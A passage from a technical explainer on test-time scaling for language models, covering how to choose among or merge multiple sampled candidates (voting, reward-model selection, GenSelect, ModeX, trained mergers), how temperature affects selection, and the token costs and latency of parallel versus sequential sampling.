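The cautious rule also reduces the gain when the scorer is good. With the Skywork scorer, Qwen3.5-4B gained 3.1 points from always using 256 candidates but only 2.2 on average with the cautious rule.

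### Voting among the top-scored candidates

Majority of the Bests, a method from Rakhsha and colleagues, combines voting, which ignores the scores, with best-of-n, which ignores how often an answer appears. It draws many random groups of m candidates from the n already generated, allowing repeats, and takes the highest-scoring candidate from each group. It then returns the most common final answer among these winners. The model doesn't need to generate more output because the method only reuses existing candidates.

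A formula gives the same result without drawing any groups. If the candidates are ranked from the lowest score (r = 1) to the highest (r = n), each one receives a vote of weight

(r/n)ᵐ − ((r − 1)/n)ᵐ

With m = 1, every candidate has the same weight, so the method is an ordinary vote. With a very large m, the top candidate has nearly all the weight, as in best-of-n. With n = 10 and m = 3, the top three candidates have weights of 0.27, 0.22 and 0.17. If the top one is wrong but the next two share the right answer, best-of-n fails, while this method puts the right answer ahead by 0.39 to 0.27 before counting the other seven candidates. Setting m to the square root of n worked about as well as a more elaborate way of choosing m.

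Rakhsha and colleagues tested their method with three models, two reward models and five benchmarks, and it beat best-of-n in 25 of the 30 combinations. The table gives accuracy for Qwen2.5-3B with 128 candidates and a 3-billion-parameter scorer.

| Benchmark | Best-of-n | Plain vote | Majority of the Bests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition maths | 64.0% | 66.4% | 70.0% |
| University-level maths | 66.1% | 65.6% | 69.3% |
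| University-level chemistry | 49.0% | 52.5% | 56.5% |
| School maths | 81.0% | 80.4% | 82.9% |
| Common sense | 77.7% | 76.2% | 77.4% |

Comparing the method only with best-of-n can exaggerate its benefit. On competition maths with a Llama model and the other scorer, it beat best-of-n by 11.4 points, but best-of-n scored 9 points below a plain vote. Adding up the scores for each answer, a simpler way of combining votes and scores, matched the method's 62.9%.

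The method works best when the correct answer is the most likely winner of a group but far from certain to win. When the most likely winner is wrong, the method almost always returns that wrong answer, while best-of-n might sometimes pick the correct one by chance. It can also do worse than best-of-n when the scorer is accurate but the model is seldom right, since each group is less likely than the full set to contain a correct candidate.

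### Having a model compare the candidates

Language models are often better at finding errors when they compare solutions than when they grade each one alone. In *GenSelect*, Toshniwal, Sorokin and colleagues (2025) give a reasoning model summaries of up to 16 candidates and ask it for the number of the best one. For 64 candidates, they compare four groups of 16 and then the four winners, which takes five comparisons in two rounds. Comparing two candidates at a time takes 63 comparisons in six rounds, with about the same accuracy.

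In one experiment, Alibaba's reasoning model QwQ-32B generated 64 solutions to each of 256 competition maths problems and then chose among the solutions to each one.

| How the answer was chosen | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One candidate | 60.0% |
| Plain vote | 68.4% |
| Model trained to score maths solutions | 66.8% |
| QwQ judging each solution alone | 69.1% |
| QwQ comparing solutions, once | 72.1% |
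| QwQ comparing solutions, eight times, then a vote | 73.4% |
| Coverage | 85.2% |

Eight rounds of comparison solved about 13 more problems than the vote but still missed about 30 that at least one candidate had solved.

Comparing candidates takes compute that could have gone into generating more of them. With QwQ, 16 solutions followed by 16 comparisons scored 71.9%, while a vote over 32 solutions scored 68.0%. The stronger DeepSeek-R1-0528 scored 87.1% with comparisons and 84.4% with the vote. At a smaller budget, DeepSeek did slightly better with a vote over eight solutions (82.8%) than with four solutions and four comparisons (82.4%). Comparisons also make the user wait longer because they cannot start until the solutions are finished.

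The selector can be a small model. Toshniwal, Ficek and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Generative Selection for Best-of-N*, trained selectors with 1.7 billion parameters, using reinforcement learning that rewarded them for picking a correct candidate. Each set of candidates used in training had 2 to 16 answers, of which at least one and at most half were correct. The table shows accuracy when choosing among eight candidates, with the maths selector on the three maths competitions and the code selector on LiveCodeBench. HMMT is a maths tournament run by Harvard and MIT students.

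| Candidates from | Benchmark | One candidate | Vote | Untrained selector | Trained selector | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | AIME 2024 | 45.4% | 63.3% | 48.8% | 65.0% | 70.0% |
| | AIME 2025 | 37.9% | 52.6% | 38.3% | 54.2% | 60.0% |
| | HMMT 2025 | 25.0% | 25.0% | 26.7% | 36.3% | 53.3% |
| | LiveCodeBench | 33.5% | n/a | 34.7% | 36.8% | 45.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | AIME 2024 | 76.3% | 83.8% | 78.8% | 85.8% | 90.0% |
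| | AIME 2025 | 69.2% | 76.7% | 72.9% | 78.3% | 86.7% |
| | HMMT 2025 | 40.4% | 50.0% | 46.3% | 56.3% | 56.7% |
| | LiveCodeBench | 55.8% | n/a | 55.6% | 56.5% | 67.0% |

Before training, the small selector chose among the 1.7B model's candidates barely better than chance. After training, it beat the vote on every maths set, though its lead on the AIME sets was at most about two points, or less than one problem out of 30. The clearest gains were on HMMT. On code, it closed little of the gap between a single candidate's accuracy and coverage, especially with the 8B model's candidates. The team suggests that unit tests gave less reliable training signals than checks of maths answers, and that comparing programs requires broader understanding.

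### Picking the most typical text

Nobody can count identical answers when the task is to write a summary or a program, because almost every candidate is worded differently. Choi and Li (2026), in *ModeX*, extend voting to such tasks by looking for the candidate most like the others:

1. Compare every pair of candidates by the share of their words, two-word sequences and three-word sequences that they have in common.
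2. Treat the candidates as points in a network, with stronger links between more similar texts, and find the split into two groups that cuts the least linkage relative to the size of the groups.
3. Keep the larger group and split it again, until no clean split remains.
4. Return the candidate with the greatest total similarity to the rest of the final group.

The method needs no verifier and no further model output. A variant, ModeX-Lite, saves compute by splitting the set of candidates once every 100 tokens during generation and dropping the less typical ones. The table shows results with 16 candidates from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model.

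| How the answer was chosen | Python tasks solved | Maths problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| One candidate | 69.9% | 71.0% |
| Language model as judge | 65.2% | 74.7% |
| Candidate with the least uncertain tokens | 73.2% | 78.0% |
| ModeX | 75.6% | 78.0% |
| ModeX-Lite | 78.7% | 75.3% |
| Best-of-n with a reward model | not tested | 82.0% |

Choosing the candidate with the least uncertain tokens tied with ModeX on maths here, and did slightly better when a Llama-family model wrote programs, scoring 33.5% against 32.3%. A good reward model beat both methods on maths. With a Llama model, it reached 63.0%, compared with 49.3% for ModeX.

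On news summaries, ModeX and ModeX-Lite both beat the reward model at choosing among the Qwen candidates. This result may overstate how well ModeX chooses, because the summaries were scored by word overlap with a reference summary, and ModeX also compares candidates by word overlap.

ModeX is a form of voting, so if most candidates share an error, it will pick a typical example of that error. It can also pass over a good candidate that expresses the right content in unusual words, a limitation that Choi and Li acknowledge.

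### Why a high temperature suits an exact verifier

Since a bad candidate can lower selected accuracy but not coverage, the method of selection affects which temperature is best.

Suppose raising the temperature lowers p on a question from 5% to 3%. With 100 candidates and an exact verifier, coverage drops from 99% to 95%. With the verifier that accepts 90% of correct candidates and 5% of wrong ones, selected accuracy drops from 49% to 36%, because a larger share of the accepted candidates is wrong.

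A mix of temperatures has the same problem. Adding 100 candidates from a temperature that never produces a correct answer leaves coverage unchanged, but the unreliable verifier accepts some of them, which cuts selected accuracy from 49% to about 32%. The loss would be smaller if the high-temperature candidates were so garbled that the verifier rejected nearly all of them.

Raising the temperature can also weaken a vote by shrinking the lead of the most common answer. In the earlier bike example, raising T from 1 to 2 cut the probability of 40 from 70% to 19% and that of 25 from 20% to 10%. If 40 is right, its lead exceeds the random variation after about 3 candidates at T = 1 but only after about 37 at T = 2. If 25 is right, a higher temperature can raise coverage, but the vote will still pick 40 because it is the most common answer at every temperature in that example.

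In real models, a higher temperature could sometimes change which answer is most common. The probability of a final answer is the sum of the probabilities of all the texts that end in it, so as the temperature rises, an answer with many unlikely texts can overtake one with a single likely text. Bay and Yearick predict that settings which spread the answers more widely will raise the highest accuracy that voting can reach. They have published a plan to test this on at least 200 problems, with at least 256 candidates per problem at each setting, but have not yet run the test.

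Lower temperatures have mostly worked better in existing measurements when selection is imperfect. Chow and colleagues found this in tests with a fallible verifier, and TURN sets a lower temperature for a vote than for best-of-n. Orly and colleagues found high temperatures best for large budgets, but those temperatures maximise coverage, so a moderate temperature is the safer starting point for a vote or an unreliable scorer.

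## Merging candidates into a new answer

A merging model, or merger, writes a new answer, whereas a vote or a scorer returns one of the candidates. In their survey of test-time scaling, Zhang and colleagues call merging "fusion" and choosing a candidate "selection", and they present fusion as a solution when the candidates are poor. The merger can be the model that wrote the candidates or a different one.

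### What the merger reads and returns

The steps are much the same in most systems:

1. Draw n candidates for the question.
2. Shorten each one to the part that the merger will read.
3. Put the question, the shortened candidates and an instruction into one prompt.
4. Have the merger write a complete answer, and return that answer to the user.

Short solutions can go into the merging prompt whole. *Learning to Reason Across Parallel Samples for LLM Reasoning* (Qi, Ye and colleagues, 2025) put five complete maths solutions into the prompt, and dropped training questions whose five solutions together exceeded 4,000 tokens. Reasoning models write far more because they work through the problem at length before setting out a solution. *The Majority is not always right* (Zhao, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2025) used such a model, which averaged over 10,000 tokens per answer, and kept only the solution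 that followed the working. *KARL* (Databricks AI Research, 2026) built an agent that answers questions by searching document collections over many steps, and gave the merger only the final answer from each run.

The mergers' instructions also differ. Qi and colleagues asked the merger to identify the one correct answer among the candidates, which is close to selection. Zhao and colleagues told it that any, all or none of the solutions might be right, and asked it to correct mistakes, fill gaps and combine useful ideas. The Databricks merger could also search the documents again before answering. In all three systems the merger writes its own answer, whereas a GenSelect model returns only a candidate's number.

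### Answers that come in parts

Merging helps most when an answer has separate parts, as a report or a list of facts does. Suppose a full answer contains ten facts. Each of five candidates has a 50% chance of including any given fact, and each adds one false item that no other candidate lists.

| Answer returned | True facts, on average | False items |
|---|---|---|
| One candidate | 5.0 | 1 |
| The candidate with the most true facts | 6.8 | 1 |
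| Items that at least two candidates list | 8.1 | 0 |
| Every item that any candidate lists | 9.7 | 5 |

Each candidate has about one chance in 1,000 of containing all ten facts, so even a perfect selector will almost never return a complete answer. But the five candidates together usually contain nearly all of the facts.

When an answer has only one part, such as the final number in a competition problem, merging can help only by combining the candidates' reasoning. If three candidates end in 15, 28 and 508, combining those numbers is useless, but the merged answer could use a correct set-up from one candidate and correct arithmetic from another.

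Merging candidates may not require a model when code can match their parts. In *Token Optimization and Context Window Management in Multi-Agent AI Workflows*, Shamay (2026) had DeepSeek-V3.2 pick out important items from one person's emails, chats and meetings five times. Each item had an identifier, so a few lines of code could combine the five lists. When asked to merge the lists, the same model did no better than the code and tended to drop true items that appeared in only one list. The test mainly rewarded finding true items, which favours the code's combined list, and it covered one model and one person's messages.

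Other outputs have parts that software cannot easily match. In *Beyond Prompts* (2026), models report the errors in a translation. Two models may find the same error but mark different words or rate its severity differently, so it is not obvious how to count votes. Claude Opus 4.6 merged its own report with those of GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and the merged reports agreed with human experts' markings of errors at least as well as the experts agreed with each other. Claude was much better at merging than GPT-5.4, although it found fewer errors when working alone. The best model for writing candidates may therefore not be the best for merging them.

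### From several models to several samples of one

Early systems merged the outputs of different models. LLM-Blender (2023) ranked candidates by comparing them in pairs, then used a trained model to fuse them. Mixture-of-Agents (2024) required no additional training. It had several models answer the question, then gave all their answers to another model with an instruction to write a better one. It could also add rounds in which every model wrote its own merged answer, before a final model merged those.

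In *Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested whether the benefit of Mixture-of-Agents came from using different models. They repeated its set-up with six open models, then replaced the six answers with six samples from the strongest model, WizardLM-2. The same 110-billion-parameter Qwen model merged the answers in both cases. They compared the results on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark of everyday instructions. Its win rate is how often a GPT-4 judge preferred the answer to one written by GPT-4, adjusted for length.

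| Method | Model calls | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| One answer from WizardLM-2 | 1 | 53.1% |
| Six models, merged once | 7 | 59.1% |
| Six models, merged over two rounds | 13 | 65.4% |
| Six samples of WizardLM-2, most consistent one chosen | 7 | 60.2% |
| Six samples of WizardLM-2, merged | 7 | 65.7% |

The last two rows compare selection with merging at the same cost, and merging did better by 5.5 points. These are open-ended requests, where a good answer can combine ideas from several drafts.

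The gains were smaller on questions with one right answer. Merging six samples from the best model for each task raised accuracy from 66.2% to 69.0% on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, and from 49.5% to 52.6% on CRUX, a test of predicting the inputs or outputs of short Python functions. On competition maths, accuracy rose from 69.6% to 69.8%, but with only three samples, because the maths model could not take a longer prompt. When a general-purpose Qwen model merged the maths model's answers instead, accuracy fell to 68.4%, below the maths model's accuracy with a single answer. Merging can therefore reduce accuracy when the merging model is weaker in the subject than the model that wrote the candidates.

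*HERIT* (2026) reports the same pattern for translating Hanja, the Chinese characters of historical Korean documents, into English. Merging the drafts beat picking the best one, and drafts from one model gave better results at lower cost than drafts from several.

### What temperature did in these experiments

Li and colleagues drew the candidates at T = 0.7 in their main comparisons and ran the merger at T = 0. In a further analysis, they varied both the temperature, from 0.5 to 1.2, and the mix of models, which gave more than 70 sets of candidates per benchmark. They fitted a linear formula that predicts merged accuracy from a set's quality (the average accuracy of its candidates) and its diversity (roughly, how many different answers it contained), but did not report results by temperature. The table shows the predicted change, in points, for a rise of one standard deviation in quality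 or diversity.

| Benchmark | Higher quality | Higher diversity |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | +2.6 | +1.8 |
| CRUX | +4.5 | +1.4 |
| Competition maths | +4.7 | +2.8 |

Quality and diversity both helped, but quality helped more. Raising the temperature usually increases diversity and eventually lowers quality. By this formula, if a higher temperature lowers quality by one standard deviation, diversity has to rise by 1.4 standard deviations on MMLU, 1.7 on maths and 3.2 on CRUX to offset the loss. These figures are a rough guide at best, since much of the variation came from swapping models. But the best merged results came from sets with high quality and fairly low diversity, which suggests using a moderate temperature.

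Qi and colleagues used a temperature of 0.5 for all their candidates, while Zhao and colleagues used 1.5 in training and 1 in testing. Neither team compared temperatures or mixed them within a set of candidates, so it remains unclear whether merging works better with one temperature or several.

### Training a model to merge

Zhao and colleagues trained a merger to produce the right answer when only a minority of the candidates contain it. They started from Qwen3-1.7B and about 40,000 maths problems with known answers. For each problem, the same model wrote 128 solutions, which they divided into 16 sets of eight. They called a set hard if its most common answer was wrong and easy if it was right. The merger read a set, wrote a solution, and received a reward of 1 if the final answer was correct and 0 otherwise.

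The mix of hard and easy sets in training strongly affected the merger's score. On AIME 2024, the untrained model scored 63.6% as a merger. Training on hard sets alone raised this to 64.2%, and training on every set, most of them easy, raised it to 66.2%. Training on all the hard sets plus half as many easy ones gave 70.7%. The team had expected that using only hard sets would make rewards too rare, and that using mostly easy ones would give the model too little practice at overruling a majority.

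The table gives the results with eight candidates at T = 1. Each benchmark has 30 problems, and the team averaged over 16 sets per problem to reduce noise.

| Candidates from | Benchmark | One candidate | Vote | Untrained merger | Trained merger | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | AIME 2024 | 50.9% | 67.9% | 63.6% | 70.7% | 76.5% |
| | AIME 2025 | 35.7% | 45.9% | 44.9% | 50.0% | 61.4% |
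| | HMMT 2024 | 22.5% | 29.0% | 29.5% | 33.3% | 36.7% |
| | HMMT 2025 | 22.8% | 26.7% | 27.9% | 32.1% | 44.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | AIME 2024 | 74.2% | 81.6% | 79.9% | 82.4% | 85.6% |
| | AIME 2025 | 69.3% | 78.7% | 76.7% | 79.7% | 83.5% |
| | HMMT 2024 | 41.6% | 44.6% | 48.6% | 53.0% | 61.7% |
| | HMMT 2025 | 46.0% | 56.4% | 57.6% | 60.7% | 65.5% |

The trained merger beat the vote in every row, by between 0.8 and 8.4 points. Its lead was largest when the most common answer had few votes and disappeared when most candidates agreed. One problem was to count the amounts up to 1,000 cents for which a simple rule for choosing coins uses the fewest coins. Only one of the eight candidates had the right answer, 610. The merger found that this candidate had counted 390 exceptions while another had counted 750, redid the count, and chose 390.

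Training the solver on the same problems instead raised its single-answer accuracy by at most 4.7 points, so extra maths training alone does not explain the gain. One model trained to both solve problems and merge answers merged almost as well as the separate merger.

Qi and colleagues had trained a similar model, the Sample Set Aggregator, a few months earlier. Its versions ranged from 0.5 to 3 billion parameters and learned from five candidates per question. Averaged over five maths benchmarks, the largest version reached 56.1%, compared with 49.7% for a vote, 53.0% for a 7-billion-parameter scoring model and 59.7% for coverage. On candidates from a Llama model whose outputs were not in its training data, it scored 42.0%, above the vote (39.5%) but below the scoring model (43.4%).

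### Do mergers write anything new?

No merger in these tables exceeded the coverage limit, though merging could in theory do so. To find out why, Qi and colleagues sorted their largest merger's answers by whether the same final answer appeared among the candidates.

| Benchmark | Right, matches a candidate | Right, new | Wrong, with a correct candidate available | Wrong, with none available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
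| School maths | 87.7% | 5.5% | 2.5% | 4.3% |
| Competition maths | 75.6% | 3.6% | 7.8% | 13.0% |
| AMC 2023 | 52.5% | 5.0% | 22.5% | 20.0% |
| AIME 2024 | 13.3% | 0.0% | 13.3% | 73.3% |
| Olympiad problems | 34.9% | 4.9% | 8.0% | 52.2% |

Nearly all the merger's right answers were already among the candidates. Even the "new" column overstates how many were original. When the team read those cases, they found that in most of them a candidate already had the right answer, but in a format the grading software could not read.

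A merger can match one candidate's answer without copying it, by combining half-right arguments from two others. But this merger seldom combined arguments. Its responses shrank rapidly during training, until it often repeated the placeholder text from its instructions instead of giving its reasoning. Training it to answer without reasoning reduced accuracy only slightly.

Toshniwal and colleagues cite this result as a reason to train selectors instead. They also argue that software can check all the candidates once before a selector is trained, then look up the reward for any choice, whereas a merging model writes a new text on every attempt, and each one has to be checked. Checking is quick for maths answers but slow for programs with long-running tests, and harder still for reports.

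Their selector and Zhao and colleagues' merger can be compared fairly closely because both teams trained Qwen3-1.7B with reinforcement learning and tested it on eight candidates. The table shows how much of the gap between single-candidate accuracy and coverage each model closed.

| Candidates from | Benchmark | Trained selector | Trained merger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | AIME 2024 | 80% | 77% |
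| | AIME 2025 | 74% | 56% |
| | HMMT 2025 | 40% | 43% |
| Qwen3-8B | AIME 2024 | 70% | 72% |
| | AIME 2025 | 52% | 73% |
| | HMMT 2025 | 97% | 75% |

The selector averages 69% and the merger 66%. These figures don't show that either is better, because each team drew its own candidates and one or two problems can change the percentages a lot. Still, on questions with one short answer, the merger's ability to write a new answer seems to have helped little so far.

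### Parallel runs of a search agent

The evidence against the copying objection comes from tasks where each run finds only some of the information. Databricks trained KARL from an open model, GLM 4.5 Air, and tested it on six sets of questions about document collections. Graders looked for an average of 14.7 items per answer on one set (lists of entities from an encyclopedia), 10.5 on PMBench (facts from the company's meeting notes) and 7.1 on a set of biomedical reports. Two other sets had a single item per answer.

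The team ran the KARL agent 5 to 20 times per question and had the same model merge the final answers. Scores rose with the number of runs but gained little beyond 15. The team suspects that by then coverage had nearly stopped growing and the merging prompt had become too long. With three runs, KARL scored above Claude Sonnet 4.6 on the whole benchmark, and with ten it matched Claude Opus 4.6.

On PMBench, with five runs, the merged answer was better than all five originals 23.7% of the time, which no selector could have achieved. Some of the improvement may come from a little extra research, because the merger could search the documents too. With ten runs, it took an average of 2.1 turns on PMBench, which leaves room for about one search per question. PMBench also has only 57 questions, and the team doesn't report how often the merged answer beat all the originals on the other five sets.

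On BrowseComp-Plus, where the answer is a single name or fact, the best method was instead a guided search. At each step, the software generated two continuations and kept the one that a small scoring model rated more likely to lead to a correct answer. It repeated the search several times and took a vote weighted by the scores. This reached 70.4%, above the level where merging stopped improving. The comparison isn't quite even, since the team ran the guided search on a version of KARL trained only for this benchmark.

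### When the majority is wrong

A merger that reads eight solutions can simply pick the most common answer. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Consolidating Reasoning with Test-Time Training*, tested for this on sets of eight candidates from several models, four to seven of them correct. They swapped the final answers so that most candidates ended in a wrong answer, but left the reasoning unchanged. This should have had little effect on a merger that followed the reasoning. Before the swap, a prompted merger and one trained by reinforcement learning scored 80% to 90% on several benchmarks. After it, the prompted merger's score fell by up to 52 points and the trained merger's by up to 64, and both often scored below 30%.

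The test is artificial, because in practice, when most candidates agree on a wrong answer, their reasoning usually supports it. The merger could be more likely to adopt the wrong answer in such cases, since there would be no contradiction to detect.

Wu, Chen and colleagues propose a method, TTT-Consolidate, in which the merger never reads the candidates in its prompt:

1. Attach a small set of extra parameters to the model and leave the rest unchanged.
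2. Adjust the extra parameters for a few steps so that the model predicts the candidates' text better.
3. Give the adjusted model the question alone and have it write an answer.

The team trained the extra parameters' starting values beforehand on 12,810 maths problems so that the second step would make the model better at the third. In the swapping test, this method lost only 5 to 17 points.

It also did much better than the prompted merger when all eight candidates were wrong. On AIME 2025, a 4-billion-parameter model scored 69.5% this way, compared with 32.9% for the prompted merger. But the same model scored 71.7% when it reasoned at length without the candidates. Across all ten benchmarks, merging scored 4.5 points lower than this long reasoning when every candidate was wrong, and 10 points higher when up to three of the eight were correct. These results suggest that a fresh attempt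 with long reasoning works better than merging wrong candidates, even though those candidates may contain useful steps.

This also complicates the most striking example from Zhao and colleagues. Eight candidates had all answered a geometry problem incorrectly, with answers including 15, 28 and 508. Their merger calculated the area of a triangle as 510, reconsidered because one candidate had answered 508, and finally kept 510, which was correct. It may have built on the candidates' ideas, or it may have solved the problem as a ninth candidate would have.

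### Long prompts

The merger's prompt grows in proportion to n. Eight full answers from the reasoning model in Zhao and colleagues' tests would come to more than 80,000 tokens, so they passed on only the written solutions. Qi and colleagues' merger, trained on five candidates, did worse when given 20, but Zhao and colleagues' merger, trained on eight, kept improving with larger sets. The limit therefore depends partly on the model and its training. More text does not help if it contains nothing the merger can use. When Wu, Chen and colleagues raised the number of wrong candidates from 2 to 16, the prompted merger's accuracy rose only from 4.3% to 4.7%, while TTT-Consolidate's rose from 15.2% to 26.5%.

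Li and colleagues avoid long prompts by merging in stages. At each stage, the merger reads three copies of the current merged answer and three new candidates, then writes the next version. Repeating the current answer makes the merger less likely to abandon it. With up to 30 samples, merging in stages did about as well as merging everything at once, or slightly better, but with both methods extra samples sometimes raised accuracy and sometimes lowered it.

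### Errors from high-temperature candidates

A merger reads bad candidates that an exact verifier would discard, and may repeat their mistakes. None of these teams measured how often errors from high-temperature candidates end up in merged answers. The closest evidence is from Li and colleagues, who merged 30 samples from one model on MMLU and then added samples from a second. Accuracy rose by about 2 points when the second model was equally good, but fell by more than 1.5 points when it was about 5 points weaker.

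For an answer made of parts, the harm depends on how strict the merger is. In the ten-fact example, suppose a higher temperature raises each candidate's chance of finding each fact from 50% to 55% and its number of false items from one to three. A merger that keeps everything gains about 0.1 true facts and ten false items. A merger that keeps only items listed by at least two candidates goes from 8.1 true facts to 8.7 and still has no false ones, as long as the candidates don't invent the same things.

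## What the extra compute costs and how the method is used now

Companies that sell access to language models charge by the token, and they charge more for tokens the model writes than for tokens it reads. Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's most capable generally available model, costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, according to the company's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide*. Anthropic can also store a processed prompt and reuse it for later requests at $0.20 per million tokens. Candidates for the same task share a prompt, so the customer pays to process it only once.

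### The bill for one task

Suppose a programmer sends a bug report and the relevant code, totaling 50,000 tokens, and each candidate takes 10,000 tokens to write. Anthropic's *Claude Platform* lists a 25% surcharge for storing a prompt, compared with reading it once, for an earlier model, Fable 5. The table uses the same figure as an assumption for Fable 5.2. The model then chooses a candidate as in GenSelect, with one comparison for eight candidates and five for 64. It reads 1,000 tokens from each candidate and writes 5,000 tokens per comparison.

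| | n = 1 | n = 8 | n = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the prompt | $0.40 | $0.57 | $1.13 |
| Writing the candidates | $0.40 | $3.20 | $25.60 |
| Choosing one | none | $0.27 | $1.59 |
| Total | $0.80 | $4.04 | $28.32 |

Eight candidates cost five times as much as one, and 64 cost 35 times as much. If every request were charged the full input price, reading the prompt 64 times would cost $25.60, as much as writing all the candidates. A maths problem with a 200-token prompt has almost no input to share between candidates, so the cost grows nearly in proportion to the number of candidates.

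The length of a candidate is hard to predict. Reasoning models write from a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens before they answer, according to OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, and OpenAI bills these hidden tokens as output. A candidate that reasons for 30,000 tokens and then gives a one-line answer costs $1.20 at Fable 5.2's price. People who can wait for results can send work in batches, for which Anthropic halves its prices.

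### Waiting for the slowest candidate

A vote or comparison can start only when every candidate is finished, so the wait is as long as the slowest one takes. Suppose each candidate has a 90% chance of taking two minutes and a 10% chance of taking ten. The chance of a ten-minute wait is 10% with one candidate, 57% with eight and 99.9% with 64. The average wait rises from 2.8 minutes to 6.6 and then to 10, not counting judging time.

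One remedy is to start more candidates than necessary and ignore the slowest. If the software starts ten and uses the first eight to finish, the chance of a ten-minute wait falls from 57% to 7%, and the model generates at most 25% more output. But the slowest candidates may have reasoned longest about a hard question, so the software may discard the best ones. A limit on output tokens also shortens the wait, but OpenAI warns that a request can reach its limit before it produces any visible answer, and the user still pays for it.

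Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) describe a fast mode for Fable 5.2 that writes up to 2.5 times as many tokens per second at twice the price. For the same price, a user could instead generate two candidates at normal speed.

With an exact verifier, the software can return the first candidate that passes, and extra candidates then shorten the wait.

### The price of one more solved task

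The average cost per candidate does not show how quickly the benefit of extra candidates falls. The table gives the cost of 100 tasks from the earlier benchmark at the prices above, assuming that reliable tests replace the judge. Half the tasks are easy, with a 50% success rate, and half are hard, with a 1% success rate. In the last two columns, the software draws one candidate at a time and stops when one passes.

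| n | Tasks solved | Cost, all n drawn | Per additional task | Cost, stopping at a pass | Per additional task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25.5 | $80 | $3 | $80 | $3 |
| 8 | 53.7 | $377 | $11 | $248 | $6 |
| 64 | 73.7 | $2,673 | $114 | $1,063 | $41 |

Going from 8 to 64 candidates costs $114 for each additional task solved, ten times as much as going from one to eight. If the software stops once a candidate passes, the cost per additional task solved levels off at about $41, because each further candidate costs $0.41 and has a 1% chance of solving a hard task. Without stopping, the cost keeps rising because more and more candidates go to tasks already solved.

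A programmer can use the same reasoning to decide when to stop. After eight failures, the next candidate has a 1.2% chance of passing, so it is worth drawing only if a fix is worth more than about $34. A fix may be worth far more than that for a bug in a payment system and far less for a homework question.

Real selectors increase the compute needed for each additional solved task. Bahrami and colleagues ran a coding agent eight times on each of 500 bugs and fixed about 36 more than a single run per bug would have. The 3,500 extra runs came to nearly 100 per additional fix, compared with 1.5 runs per fix when the agent ran once per bug. With a perfect selector, each additional fix would have taken about 50 runs. When Brown and colleagues went from 100 to 10,000 candidates on competition maths, they drew about 1.1 million candidates for each additional problem their selector got right.

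Several parallel runs of a cheaper model can cost less than using a more expensive one. According to *KARL*, the Databricks search agent kept up with the Claude models by using parallel runs, and it still cost less and finished sooner.

### Parallel candidates or one revised attempt

The compute for eight candidates could instead go toward one long attempt or several rounds of revision. Gu, De and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared revision with parallel sampling in *Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models* (2026). They tested Qwen3 models, Gemini 2.5, and smaller models trained on DeepSeek-R1's output, using the 30 problems of AIME 2025 and 167 programming problems from LiveCodeBench.

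In the parallel runs, the team took a majority vote on the maths problems. On the programming problems, they chose the program that passed the most tests, using each problem's example tests and others that Gemini wrote. In the sequential runs, the model answered, received an instruction such as "Please re-answer", and wrote up to eight solutions in a row. In one version it saw only its last solution, and in another it saw all the earlier ones.

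With the same number of solutions, parallel sampling did better on both maths and programming problems. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, its lead in programming was largest on the hard problems. In maths, asking the model to find faults in its previous answer worked worse than asking it to answer again, and the Qwen3 models sometimes became less accurate with each round.

Gu and colleagues tested three explanations. The first was that voting and scoring give the parallel runs an advantage. They applied the same vote to the solutions in each sequence, but this did not help on the maths problems. Picking the best program from each sequence narrowed but did not close the gap on programming, and with a perfect verifier the gap remained or grew.

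The second explanation was that earlier solutions make the prompt too long. To test it, the team put unrelated code in front of each programming problem. Gemini 2.5 Flash solved 62.2% of the problems without the added code and 63.2% with 32,000 tokens of it. The best of eight solutions was right 77.8% of the time in both cases.

The third explanation, that a model explores less once it has seen an answer, fits the evidence best. Gemini 2.5 Flash reasoned much less in later rounds, and with up to eight solutions in the sequence it averaged under 2,000 tokens of reasoning. Its programs were also more alike when each one followed from the last, averaging 0.963 on a scale where 1 means identical in meaning, compared with 0.877 when it wrote them in parallel. In one sequence, Qwen3-14B gave 147 as both its seventh and eighth answers, with almost the same argument, when the correct answer was 735.

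The researchers found attention patterns in Qwen3-14B associated with copying earlier text, whether the earlier answers were right or wrong. They showed these patterns for only a few questions, so this evidence is weaker than the similarity measurements.

The team reran the programming test and gave each model the errors from the hidden tests that decided whether a program was correct. With this feedback, sequential sampling caught up with parallel sampling for two of the three models. Programmers seldom have such tests, but the result suggests that revision helps more when the model gets good feedback from outside.

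The comparison gives each method the same number of solutions, which favours parallel sampling. If a first solution takes 10,000 tokens and each of seven revisions takes 2,000, the whole sequence takes 24,000 tokens, while eight parallel candidates take 80,000. The sequence uses about as many tokens as 2.4 parallel candidates, and Gu and colleagues did not test whether it beats two or three of them. It is slower than parallel sampling, though, because each revision must wait for the one before.

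Parallel sampling has also been combined with revision by drawing candidates that could see earlier solutions. Seeing more earlier solutions helped when only one new candidate was drawn, but with several, starting from the question alone worked better. So revision may suit cases where there is only enough compute for one more attempt, while with enough for eight, it would be better to start each one afresh.

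Spending the money on a single longer attempt also has limits. Fable 5.2 can write at most 128,000 tokens per request, about the length of 13 of the candidates above, so the budget for 64 would not fit. Longer reasoning can also stop helping well before that limit. Anthropic lets users choose an effort level, which controls how much the model reasons. It advises trying the highest level of Claude Opus 5 on demanding work but warns of diminishing returns and of overthinking on simpler tasks.

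### Spending less on easy questions

With a reliable verifier, drawing candidates one at a time uses the least compute but takes the longest. Drawing them in waves is a compromise. In the half-easy, half-hard benchmark, a first wave of eight solves 54% of the tasks, and only the rest get a second wave of 56. This uses an average of 34 candidates per task instead of 64, a saving of 47%, and no task takes more than two rounds. Checking after each candidate would save 61%. Meir and colleagues' proof about dividing a fixed budget is consistent with these results.

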